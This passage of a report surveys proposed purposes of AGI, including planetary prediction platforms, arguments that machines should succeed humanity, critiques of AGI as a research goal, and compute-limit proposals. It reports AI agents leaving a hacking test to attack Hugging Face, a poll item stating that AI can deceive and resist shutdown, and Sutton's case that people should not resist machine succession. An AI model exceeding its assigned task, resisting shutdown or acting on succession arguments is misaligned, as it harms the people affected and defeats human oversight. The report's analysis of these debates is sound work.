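Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in March 2016, has since provided some evidence on parts of the plan. It learned from conversations on Twitter, where users taught it to post racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Giving popular users more influence might not have helped, since people who provoke others often attract a following.

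More orderly methods have done better. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles. It performed about as well as a model trained on the company's own principles and showed less social bias on a standard test. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an AI to write statements for small groups in Britain who disagreed about politics. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. These experiments suggest that developers can collect values from the public and that AI can help people find common ground, but each experiment took place within a single country.

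The link also gives a badly behaved AGI access to everything it might damage. OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face only because they could reach its computers. A tight link is therefore more attractive for weak systems than for powerful ones. Goertzel and Pitt partly recognise this when they confine their argument to AGI's early stages.

### A design for planetary prediction

A current proposal for something like a global brain comes from researchers at Beijing Normal University and Swarma Research. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Save 2050*, fear that AI, economic growth and environmental damage could reach a crisis in the same period. Part of their argument concerns cities, whose economic output grows faster than their population:

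Y ∝ N^β, with β greater than 1

Here Y is output and N is population. If β is 1.15, a typical estimate, a city that doubles in population produces about 2.2 times as much. If that output speeds up the city's growth, the growth resembles the AI growth equation with r above 1, which reaches infinity in a finite time. Real cities run out of energy and materials first, so Zhang and colleagues expect a crisis.

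They want civilisation to learn to keep its own living conditions stable, and they think it must first be able to see where it is heading. Their platform would work as follows:

1. A person, institution or AI system registers a prediction with a date, a place, a probability and the assumptions behind it, including any earlier predictions it relies on.
2. Software connects the predictions and runs simulations that turn them into several possible futures.
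3. Users ask about the most likely future, or about what might happen under conditions they choose.
4. As events occur, the platform compares them with the predictions and rewards accurate forecasters. Part of the reward can go to those whose earlier predictions they used.
5. From time to time, the platform closes settled predictions and rebuilds its picture from the latest facts.

One sample question for the platform is what the weather and traffic in Beijing will be like on the evening of 5 July 2050. The weather part is a poor example of what the platform could do, because small errors grow so fast in the atmosphere that detailed forecasts fail after about two weeks. Adding more forecasters can't change that, so the platform could give only the range of weather to expect in Beijing in July.

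Long-range predictions are also hard to reward. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a promise of $100 in 2050 is worth only about $31 in 2026. Zhang and colleagues therefore want to score predictions at regular intervals and let people sell their positions, as traders do in futures markets. But nobody in 2035 will know what happens in 2050, so the price then will reflect only what other people believe. The proposed remedy is peer prediction, which scores a forecast by its relationship to other people's forecasts. This can reward honest reporting, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the forecasters share.

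Nobody has built the platform, but several of its components exist. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that AI forecasters now roughly match active human forecasters in open tournaments, at a cost of about a dollar for a good forecast. Prediction markets trade tens of billions of dollars a month, and the European Union's Destination Earth project is building detailed simulations of the planet. In comparing the platform with existing projects, Zhang and colleagues mark both long-range scoring and governance as "to be built". They hope for prototypes in one or two fields within five years and planetary participation only after 15, in 2041 at the earliest. That would be too late to warn anyone if the dangers from AI arrive in the 2030s.

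A successful platform would also influence the events it predicts. If it gave a bank a 60% chance of failing, customers might withdraw their money and make the bank fail. The proposed precautions are to state forecasts conditionally ("if no action is taken, then...") and to show several futures side by side. These would help, though frightened customers may not read the conditions.

The platform doesn't require AGI, which appears in the proposal mainly as part of the crisis. Present systems can register and summarise forecasts. If the goal is better collective foresight, a builder could pursue much of it without making machines more capable.

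### Machines as heirs

Other writers think the planet's mental life could continue, or even improve, without people.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected intelligent machines to surpass people and inherit the future, as grown children take over from their parents. He also imagined a way for some people to take part in that future, as Kurzweil's merger with machines would allow. A robot surgeon scans a thin layer of a patient's brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the program, and if she notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. At the end the skull is empty and the program runs in a new body. But even if the program behaves just like the patient, it might be a copy of her rather than the patient herself, and the button test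 can't rule that out.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, that people should prepare for machines to succeed them and shouldn't resist. In a 2025 interview he gave four reasons for thinking succession is inevitable: humanity has no single authority or agreed view about how to run the world, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power. He sees the change as a great transition in the universe, from things that copy themselves to things that minds design, and thinks people should be proud of having started it.

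The fourth reason is the weakest. People control chimpanzees partly because people are more intelligent, but the most intelligent people don't usually govern countries, because power also depends on institutions and force. Even if all four reasons were correct, they would show only that succession will happen. There could still be good reasons to delay it, just as doctors have good reasons to treat patients who will eventually die.

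Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, explicitly aims for a successor to humanity in *A Worthy Successor*, an essay whose subtitle calls this the purpose of AGI. He wants an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new abilities and forms of value. He compares life to a flame and each species to a torch, and thinks what matters is keeping the flame alight. He opposes the present race to build AGI because he thinks it would probably produce an unworthy successor, and he favours international coordination.

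Özkural (2014), in *Godseed*, asks what goals such a being could have if its designers didn't base them on human wishes. He thinks that plans for a friendly AI place too much faith in humanity. People might use it to obtain luxury homes and sports cars, and corrupt leaders might use it to oppress others. He considers eleven alternative objectives and concludes that even some that look benevolent may be dangerous. It is easy to think of harmful ways to satisfy them:

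| Objective | A harmful way to satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Maximise the number of free minds | Run billions of the simplest minds that count as free |
| Maximise intelligence | Replace farmland with data centres |
| Maximise energy production | Heat the Earth until people can't live on it |
| Preserve and spread life and culture | Fill other planets with bacteria and copies of old libraries |
| Accelerate evolution | Make survival harder, so that selection works faster |

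Özkural's main safeguards are to limit the machine's autonomy and add constraints, such as a rule against interfering with others. He rejects the idea that a badly programmed AI is likely to destroy humanity. He expects humanity's "cyber progeny" to settle other planets and would give legal rights to simulations of human brains. His position is less extreme than Sutton's because he wants these digital descendants to spread through space but would not give every machine unlimited freedom.

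James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed that life helps keep the Earth habitable, offered the most comforting version in *Novacene* (2019). He expected electronic beings to think about 10,000 times faster than people and to regard them somewhat as people regard plants. But he thought the two could live in peace, because the machines would also need a cool planet and living things help to cool it.

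Lovelock's argument gives machines more reason to keep algae and forests than to keep people. Life regulated the climate for billions of years before humans appeared, and humans are now warming the planet. The machines might also find that mirrors in orbit cool it more reliably than forests do. Lovelock's book is more a forecast than a plan, but it shows how much a hopeful view of succession depends on machines continuing to need something only living things provide.

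### Protector or successor?

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, studied how guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview series, argue about AI risk, using transcripts of 463 episodes up to April 2025. Two language models separately extracted the reasoning behind each opinion, and a third combined their results. The models divided each argument into steps, labelled each step as a fact, a forecast, a cause, a definition or a value judgement, and added unstated steps that the argument needed. This produced 1,130 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, which the models classed as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.

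A revision dated 29 September 2026 groups 36 arguments, 20 optimistic and 16 pessimistic, under the question of whether advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor. The most common optimistic argument, made by five speakers, is that AI could solve threats such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. The most common pessimistic argument, made by six, is that AI will make people obsolete and take over as the dominant species.

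Truong and colleagues conclude that people who disagree about existential risk mostly share the same values but disagree about causes, especially whether designers can foresee how a complex system will behave. The arguments about succession fit this conclusion less well. Four speakers were hopeful because machines could carry life from Earth into space even if biological humans died. Two were gloomy because machines would outlast people in space. Both groups expected much the same future, and more research into what machines will do wouldn't settle whether that future is good.

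The numbers are counts of arguments from one podcast, where about 88% of the speakers were men, so they don't measure public opinion or even expert opinion. Three language models classified the arguments as hopeful or not. All three agreed in at least 75% of cases, but they could have made the same mistakes.

### Medawar's attack

The Nobel Prize-winning biologist Peter Medawar reviewed *The Phenomenon of Man* in 1961 and thought most of it was nonsense. He complained that Teilhard used scientific words without their scientific meaning. For example, Teilhard wrote of a "radial" energy that pulls matter towards greater complexity, but he gave no way to measure it or calculate its effects, as physicists can with the energy of a thrown stone.

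Teilhard's admirers, including the biologists Julian Huxley and Theodosius Dobzhansky, valued the book as a broad vision that joined evolution with human hopes. Readers can enjoy it that way, but Teilhard asked them to read it purely as a scientific treatise, so his defenders can't easily excuse it as poetry.

A better reply is that the useful parts of the idea don't depend on the mysterious energy. Vernadsky's claims about aluminium are ordinary geology. Heylighen and Bollen described exactly how a network should change its links and then tested it on 150 words. Medawar's criticism doesn't apply to this work, though it does apply to anyone who moves from "the network learns" to "the planet is waking up" without saying what would be different if it were not.

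### Does evolution have a goal?

Natural selection works without foresight, keeping whatever reproduces well at the time. Tapeworms lost their ancestors' guts because they absorb food from their hosts. Bacteria have stayed simple for billions of years and remain far more numerous than people.

Complexity can increase without anything driving the increase, as the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued. Suppose a man starts beside a wall and steps at random towards it or away from it, but can't pass through it. After 100 steps he will be about 8 steps from the wall on average, and after 10,000 about 80, though he isn't trying to get away from it. Life started near the simplest form possible, so it too had more room to become complex than to become simpler.

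People who think evolution has a direction can point to traits that evolved more than once. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar eyes separately, and the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argues that intelligence was likely to appear for similar reasons. He may be right, but a result can be likely without being a goal. Even if evolution had a goal, it wouldn't automatically be good for people. If evolution favoured parasites, for example, doctors would still be right to fight them.

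A believer in the noosphere can also give up the claim about evolution and simply choose the aim. People often pursue aims that don't come from nature, such as making music or building hospitals. This reply works, but it removes much of the aim's authority. Sutton's great transition then becomes one possible future among several, and he has to show that it is better than the futures in which humans remain.

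### Whose values the planet has

Somebody has to decide what counts as a planet's interest, because the planet can't say. Zhang and colleagues warn that if most participants in their platform come from a few countries or classes, the supposed "planetary will" is only the will of those groups. Whoever runs the platform could also claim to speak for everyone. They compare this to the "general will", the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau's term for what a people wants as a whole, which rulers have often claimed to represent.

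Their answer is to let several rival systems represent humanity, open all of them to inspection, and allow participants to leave with the data and start another. This would make abuse harder. But if a third of the participants leave and produce a different picture of what humanity wants, there are two planetary wills, and the platform offers no way to decide which one governments should follow. Goertzel and Pitt's blend avoids this problem only where people agree.

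Özkural tries to avoid the problem by choosing goals that any civilised species could accept. But someone still has to choose between maximising wisdom and maximising the number of free minds, and other people could reasonably choose differently. Faggella's standard has the same problem, because "morally valuable" depends on who is judging.

The objection is strongest against succession. Parents may choose to sacrifice themselves for a child, but Moravec's metaphor doesn't justify a few engineers making that choice for everyone else's family. Sutton could answer that no generation has ever obtained everyone's consent before changing the world, but earlier changes such as railways didn't replace the people they affected. OpenAI, which wants people to keep control of their future, rejects succession outright.

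### How anyone would know

On Vernadsky's account, people have arguably already transformed the planet without AGI. Emily Elhacham and colleagues estimated in 2020 that human-made objects weighed about 1.1 trillion tonnes, roughly the dry weight of all living things. That figure shows little about how far reason guided the change, because weight doesn't measure how well people planned what they built.

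A global brain would be easier to test, because researchers could record a platform's forecasts in advance and compare them over thousands of questions with those of its best individual members. If the platform did consistently better, the network would contain knowledge that no member had alone. A global brain would also have to act on that knowledge. Climate scientists have predicted global warming fairly well for decades while emissions continued to rise, so good forecasts alone don't show that humanity can regulate itself.

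Nobody could confirm the Omega Point from outside, since it is supposed to be a union of minds. A worthy successor raises a similar problem, because Faggella requires it to be conscious and scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in machines. A machine's claim to be conscious would not be enough evidence, because a language model learns from texts in which people describe their feelings and can produce such descriptions whether or not it feels anything.

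For most purposes of AGI, developers can try something, see whether it worked and correct it. People who gave up control to a successor might be unable to take it back, and they might not survive to see the result. They would need reliable evidence of the successor's worth beforehand, and nobody currently knows how to obtain that evidence.

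## Reasons for not making AGI a goal

Some critics think the lack of evidence that AGI would be safe is reason enough not to build it. Others would object even if AGI were perfectly safe, because they think it is a poor research goal that distracts from better work. These objections need different answers. A precise definition of AGI, for example, would not reassure people who fear it.

### A poor goal for research

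In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2025, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues describe six "traps" that make it harder for a field to choose good goals. They argue that talk of AGI makes all six worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use the same word and assume they share a goal | News reports repeat claims about AGI without giving a definition |
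| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute | Researchers took a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers present a choice about values as a technical one | Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence |
| Goal lottery | Researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives instead of merit | Developers chase top scores on benchmarks that predict little about real use |
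| Generality debt | Researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for | Papers promise "generality", which has at least eight meanings in the field, without defining it |
| Normalised exclusion | People whom a system affects have no say in its goals | Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas |

Legg and Hutter's formula shows how mathematics can hide a value judgement. It gives the most weight to simple environments, so an agent that predicts coin tosses can outscore one that works out the shape of a molecule. Legg and Hutter base this weighting on the principle of preferring simple explanations, but a hospital choosing a system would have good reasons to give medicine more weight.

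Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also illustrate the goal lottery with deep learning, which researchers neglected for decades while industry spent heavily on expert systems. The example supports backing several approaches at once, but it doesn't count against AGI in particular, because a field that neglected AGI could be making the same mistake.

They recommend that researchers set specific goals, pursue many of them, and include more people in choosing them. For example, developers could spread computing power across different kinds of AI research instead of using most of it for AGI.

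The group admits that it can't rule out a better definition solving the problem, and it credits DeepMind's scale with avoiding some of the traps. But it argues that people like AGI as a goal because they want a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. It also expects the words "general" and "intelligence" to attract hype however carefully researchers define them.

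The group suggests that if the field must have one overall goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. This goal is at least as vague as AGI, and very close to OpenAI's mission. The group notes that established methods can test whether a technology meets people's needs. Those methods apply to a particular product and its users, so this is another argument for specific goals.

A better defence of AGI as a research goal is that it has worked. Companies that aimed at general ability built the model that reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, and a programme of narrow projects might never have produced it. Evidence could in principle settle whether that is so. But a fair comparison is difficult because the companies that want AGI also have most of the computers, and nobody knows what researchers with specific goals would have done with the same resources.

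If AGI were bound to arrive anyway, nobody would need to defend it as a goal. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines how essays by Altman and Amodei make its arrival seem inevitable. Altman presents an "Intelligence Age" as the next in a series of ages, and writes that deep learning "worked", as though nobody had to bet on it. Amodei writes that AI can take humanity more quickly to where it was already heading. The criticism fits Altman better, since Amodei's remark is about democracy and the rule of law, and he qualifies it with "if not inevitably".

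### Gebru and Torres on the ideas behind AGI

In a 2024 paper in *First Monday* on why so many people want AGI, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres point to a group of overlapping movements they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism (using technology to enhance people), extropianism and cosmism (spreading new kinds of minds through space), singularitarianism, rationalism (a community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism (using evidence to do the most good) and longtermism (giving great weight to the far future).

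Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle* from DAIR, Gebru's research institute. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, describes two waves of eugenics in their argument. Supporters of the first wanted to control who had children, while supporters of the second wanted parents to use genetic technology to choose their children's traits. Gebru and Torres think the same wish to create superior beings lies behind AGI, though they accept that not everyone who builds AGI holds these views.

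They also make a safety argument that doesn't depend on history. In an abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, they say engineers can test a system with a specific use but can't properly test an undefined one like AGI.

Suppose a diagnostic program correctly reads 3,000 X-rays chosen at random from those a hospital sees. If the program misread one X-ray in 1,000 on average, the chance of it making no mistakes would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. An engineer can therefore be fairly confident that its error rate at this hospital is below one in 1,000. But nobody can take a random sample of everything people might ask an AGI to do, so engineers can't do the same calculation for an AGI.

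Developers can reply that people are general too, and that society tests them only for particular jobs. A surgeon passes surgical exams without anyone testing how she would run a railway. Testing an AGI only on surgery is a reasonable way to approve it for surgery, as long as it only does surgery. But an AI system may not stay within its assigned task. OpenAI's agents left a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face.

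In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan replies to the historical argument. Brennan agrees that the label helps outsiders notice assumptions that opponents share. For example, Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths, but both believe that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one belief covered by the label as if they held them all, although plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. In Brennan's view, the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy.

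James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied from the political left. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which is sympathetic to transhumanism. Sennesh was a researcher at Vanderbilt University when they both appeared on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025). In an earlier article, they compared the TESCREAL label to a conspiracy theory. They wanted the left to develop its own hopeful account of technology instead of leaving the subject to billionaires.

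The movements overlap, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom fit several of the labels, so "conspiracy theory" is too harsh. But grouping people this way easily leads to mistakes. For example, *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), which also stresses the transhumanist roots of AGI, lists Kurzweil among AGI's more alarmist supporters, although he looks forward to merging with machines.

The history is also weak evidence against AGI itself. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who developed much of modern statistics, were eugenicists, but their methods still work. The history is better evidence about who chose the goal and whose interests they may have overlooked, which supports the complaint by Blili-Hamelin's group about exclusion.

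### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre thinks AGI is too dangerous to build. He directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and he reads AGI as standing for autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with only one or two of these can be useful and manageable. An online auction bidding program acts on its own but can do little besides bid. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is superhuman at one game. A small language model can discuss almost anything, though not very well. People combine all three, which is why an employer can give someone a whole job instead of a list of tasks, and a machine that combined them could replace that person.

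He expects competition and self-improvement to turn such machines into superintelligence, which he thinks nobody could control. He imagines a chief executive whose entire staff work 100 times faster than she does. While she sleeps for eight hours, each of them does 800 hours of work, or 20 ordinary working weeks.

AI companies hope to use each model to help align the next, more capable one. Aguirre compares this to a fern trying to control General Motors. The fern charms a first-grader, who writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the company's chief executive. Each step may seem to work, but the result depends on whether the chief executive cares about ferns.

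The comparison is a little unfair because researchers, unlike ferns, can test each model before relying on it. But even good checks may not be enough over many steps. If each handover independently has a 95% chance of preserving what people want, the chance that ten in a row do so is about 60%.

### Limits on computing power

Aguirre wants governments to limit computation, which they can measure more easily than intelligence. The unit of computation is the FLOP, one basic arithmetic operation such as multiplying two numbers.

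| Rule | Total computation behind a model's output | Speed of operation |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must report it | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |
| Nobody may exceed it | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

No model had used 10²⁷ FLOP when Aguirre published the proposal in March 2025. He estimates very roughly that a speed of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second takes 1,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, so the speed limit would allow about 100,000 of them. Together, those chips would reach the limit on total computation in 10⁷ seconds, or just under four months.

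Very few companies can make advanced chips. Only ASML makes the machines that etch them, and TSMC manufactures most of them. Chips could contain locks like those that make a stolen phone useless. A regulator could license a chip to do a certain amount of work and then refuse to renew the licence. It could also check where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres, because no signal travels faster than light.

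Aguirre admits that these limits are aimed mainly at superintelligence and would not stop AGI unless they were quite low. To discourage AGI, he would make developers liable for any harm caused by a system that was highly autonomous, general and intelligent, even if they had not been careless. In some cases executives would be personally liable. A developer could avoid this by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that people could reliably control it. Liability does little to prevent the worst disasters, because the company might be unable to pay and the victims might not be alive to sue. Aguirre therefore also wants a regulator to license powerful systems before they are built, much as regulators approve medicines before they are sold.

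### What Aguirre would build

Aguirre would build tool AI, which he thinks could provide almost everything people want from AGI. He argues that physics doesn't need an artificial physicist, because existing physicists could do more with better tools. If computation were limited, he expects developers would use perhaps half their allowance for general training and half for one field. The resulting system might be superhuman in that field and close to human level in others.

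He would combine several such systems in ways people could follow, with mathematical proof of important properties, such as that a person can always switch the system off. Programmers can already prove properties like this for short programs, but not for large neural networks. Aguirre also wants AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first, and a government programme on the scale of the Apollo missions to make AI secure and controllable.

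He doesn't rule out AGI forever. People might eventually decide to build it, or even to let machines run the world, but he wants them to understand the science and hold a global discussion first.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* has a narrower target than Aguirre's essay. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and doesn't mention AGI. The prohibition would stay in place until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably".

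The statement appeared on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Meghan, the Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, among the signatories. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also lists Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Mike Mullen, once America's most senior military officer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The statement's website has since shown 71,390 signatories, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

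In the announcement, Russell says this is a requirement for adequate safety measures, like the one most countries impose on new drugs, rather than a ban in the usual sense. But drug companies know which regulator will decide and what evidence it wants, while the statement doesn't specify who would judge the consensus or how many scientists must agree. Drug companies can also start by testing on a few volunteers, but nobody can test a superintelligence that way.

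The target is not entirely clear either. The website describes superintelligence as outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin requires only "most". A machine that beat everyone at 60% of tasks would be legal under the website's definition but illegal under Hardin's.

### What the poll asked

At the same time, the institute released a poll by the firm Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through a panel. It weighted their answers to match the population, and the margin of error is 2.2 percentage points.

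Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of survey respondents thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives the corresponding figures for AI at the level of human experts, which is closer to AGI, as 17% and 40%. Only 5% wanted either kind developed as quickly as possible.

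The institute's president, Max Tegmark, overstated the opposition when he concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The 95% includes people who were unsure and about 11% who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes.

The poll's wording may also have influenced the answers. Respondents first read that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that critics warn of extreme risks, though they also read about the benefits. Some people seem to have agreed with conflicting proposals. Among those who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both.

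Bryson Gillette also found that people who knew more about AI were more worried. For example, 79% of those with high scores on a knowledge test said possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. But the test included questions about whether AI can already deceive people and resist being shut down, and the correct answer was yes. Someone who had read about these dangers would score higher, which partly explains the result.

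The poll is decent evidence that most Americans want caution, since the 64% majority exceeds half by far more than the margin of error. It is weaker evidence that they reject the purpose of AGI, because 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI.

### Cures that would come later

Aguirre concedes that cures would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". He argues, however, that people can build AGI later, when it is safe, and that almost everyone would still benefit. The second claim is plausible if the delay is a few years. But at the present rate about 1.8 billion people will die in the next 30 years, and AGI can't help them if it arrives after that.

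The time lost by relying on good tools instead of AGI depends on how much faster AGI would be. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and six to test in people. If tools halve the time for discovery, the total falls from ten years to eight. If AGI makes discovery instantaneous, the total falls to six, so AGI saves two more years than the tools do. Amodei expects a larger difference because he thinks AI could also shorten the trials.

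Researchers could test this by randomly assigning similar drug projects either to scientists with specialised tools or to general AI agents under supervision, then comparing how long each takes to find a drug that passes early trials. The result would not establish how much extinction risk is worth accepting for earlier cures, which is a question of values even for economists whose models count the lives lost to delay.

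### Whether anyone could enforce a ban

Torres supports a moratorium, but Brennan can't see how governments would enforce it without threatening military action. Aguirre has a more detailed answer because his plan relies on chips. A site with 100,000 H100 chips needs more than 100 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide. But a government that wanted such a site could build it openly and refuse inspection, so his plan requires at least the United States and China to decide for themselves that they don't want superintelligence.

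Technical progress would also weaken the limits. Aguirre cites research showing that the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable models, five years of progress would make each operation worth almost 100 of today's. To have the same effect, the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²⁵, the level at which he now asks only for a report. The price of hardware with the same performance is also falling by about 30% a year. Chips that cost $3 billion today would cost about $85 million in ten years, which many more organisations could afford.

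Aguirre accepts that the limits will become harder to maintain but argues that they would still gain time. Much of this disagreement can be tested. Governments could pay experts to try to break the locks on chips or to hide a large training run, and could measure how many chips smugglers already get past export controls. Researchers could track how little computation it takes to match an older model. Whether rival governments would keep an agreement is harder to test in advance, though a smaller agreement, such as one to exchange reports of large training runs, would give some evidence.

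### Whether tools stay narrow

There is pressure to turn tools into agents, but tools may also become more general even if nobody lets them act alone. Aguirre gives the example of self-driving cars. A fairly small AI can do the seemingly narrow task of driving reasonably well, but it needs broad knowledge to be reliable enough for public roads. It has to know, for example, that a child may run after a ball and that a man in a costume is still a pedestrian. Aguirre also admits that pushing hard on one of his three properties tends to increase the others.

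A tool can become extremely good at one task without becoming general, as AlphaFold did. This may be because proteins obey the same physics everywhere, whereas a driver can encounter almost any situation. If so, tools for chemistry could stay narrow, but tools for law, nursing or management would gradually become more general.

Developers could investigate this by training a series of increasingly capable specialists and testing each on unrelated tasks. If a better legal model also became better at planning a military campaign, that would be evidence of drift. They could also measure how much extra training or software it takes to turn a system that only answers questions into a competent agent. If the conversion takes a few days' work, regulators would have to control the tools almost as strictly as AGI, which would delay some of the cures Aguirre expects from them.

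## How the choice of purpose changes requirements and priorities

Critics who would build only tools have to answer the same five questions as people who want AGI, and the table below compares all the answers. The comparison is original to this report and condenses what supporters of each purpose have proposed. Some of them would dispute the wording.

| Purpose | Ability needed | Autonomy | Answers to | Stopping point | Sign of failure |
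|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve hard problems | Better than experts in at least one field | Moderate, or high if it runs experiments | Whoever poses the problem | A solution that passes a test, but none for "everything" | Its answers fail independent tests |
| Surpass human performance | Better than people at most paid work | High | Its owner and customers | None once it is ahead of people | The work still needs people |
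| Help people decide | Good forecasts and clear explanations | Low | The person deciding | The person has decided | Decisions get no better, or people stop judging for themselves |
| Defend against hostile AI | A match for the attacker | High in an emergency | Its developer, a government or nobody | None while new threats can appear | A catastrophe, or a guard that nobody can remove |
| Bring about a singularity | Able to improve AI without help | Very high | Its builders, at first | None | Progress levels off, or people lose control |
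| Help the planet think together | Good at combining knowledge, and perhaps not AGI | Low to moderate | All participants, in principle | None | The network predicts no better than its best members |
| Create a successor to humanity | Beyond people in every way that matters | Complete | Nobody | People hand over control | Perhaps none that people would live to see |
| Build tools instead of AGI | Superhuman in one field | Low | Its user and a regulator | The tool does its job | The tool becomes general or starts to act alone |

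A company with two purposes can't always pursue both with one system. If it wants both an adviser and a guard, for example, it needs two systems, or one system with two sets of permissions and a reliable way to keep them apart. A second purpose can also remove a stopping point. A company that wants to cure a disease and also to bring about a singularity has no reason to stop when it finds the cure.

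### One epidemic, six teams

Suppose a new respiratory virus is spreading, and six teams each have a copy of the same general AI system. Each team has 100 units of effort to spend on staff, computing power and laboratory time. The teams differ only in what they want the system for. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Team's purpose | Drugs and lab work | Automating expert jobs | Data and monitoring | Forecasts and explanations | Security | AI research | Testing |
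|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a treatment | 55 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Replace expert labour | 10 | 50 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Advise officials | 0 | 0 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Block AI-aided misuse | 5 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Speed up AI research first | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 70 | 15 |
| Link the world's monitoring | 0 | 0 | 55 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The treatment team asks for a drug that lowers deaths among hospital patients and tests it in a randomised trial. If 100 of 1,000 untreated patients die but only 70 of 1,000 treated patients do, chance alone would rarely produce that difference, and the team can stop. It doesn't much matter whether the system can explain how it arrived at the drug, because the trial tests the drug rather than the reasoning behind it.

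The labour team wants the system to do the work of virologists, epidemiologists and laboratory technicians at least as well as they do, for less money, so it tests the system against them on the same tasks. If experts classify 95% of case reports correctly and the system classifies 97% correctly at a tenth of the cost, the team has succeeded, even if nobody was waiting for case reports and the epidemic therefore grows as fast as before. The team also has no reason to stop when the epidemic ends, since there are other experts to replace.

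The advisory team spends nothing on laboratories. Its system has to estimate what will happen if officials close schools and if they don't, and explain what would change the estimates. People who consult a good model often decide worse than the model would alone, so the team has to test officials and the system together, as well as the forecasts. It could give officials disguised versions of past epidemics, let half of them use the system, and compare the two groups' decisions.

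The misuse team worries that someone will ask an AI system how to make the virus deadlier. Suppose the system receives 10,000 questions about the virus, and 10 of them come from such people. A strict filter refuses 9 of the dangerous questions and about 500 honest ones. A lenient filter refuses 5 of the dangerous questions and about 50 honest ones. The misuse team will choose the strict filter. The treatment team has good reason to choose the lenient one, because many of the honest questions come from its own chemists. Neither team has made a technical mistake, and measuring the filters more accurately would not settle their disagreement.

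The AI research team hopes that a better system will solve the problem faster. Suppose that finding a treatment directly would take four months to discover a drug and eight to test it in people, or 12 months in total. If the team first spends six months improving the system, and the improved system discovers a drug instantly, patients still wait 14 months. Improving the system first therefore delays treatment for this epidemic, unless the system can also shorten the trials by at least two months. It might still save time over the next ten epidemics, so whether the plan is sensible depends on whether the team's purpose is to end this epidemic or to prepare for later ones.

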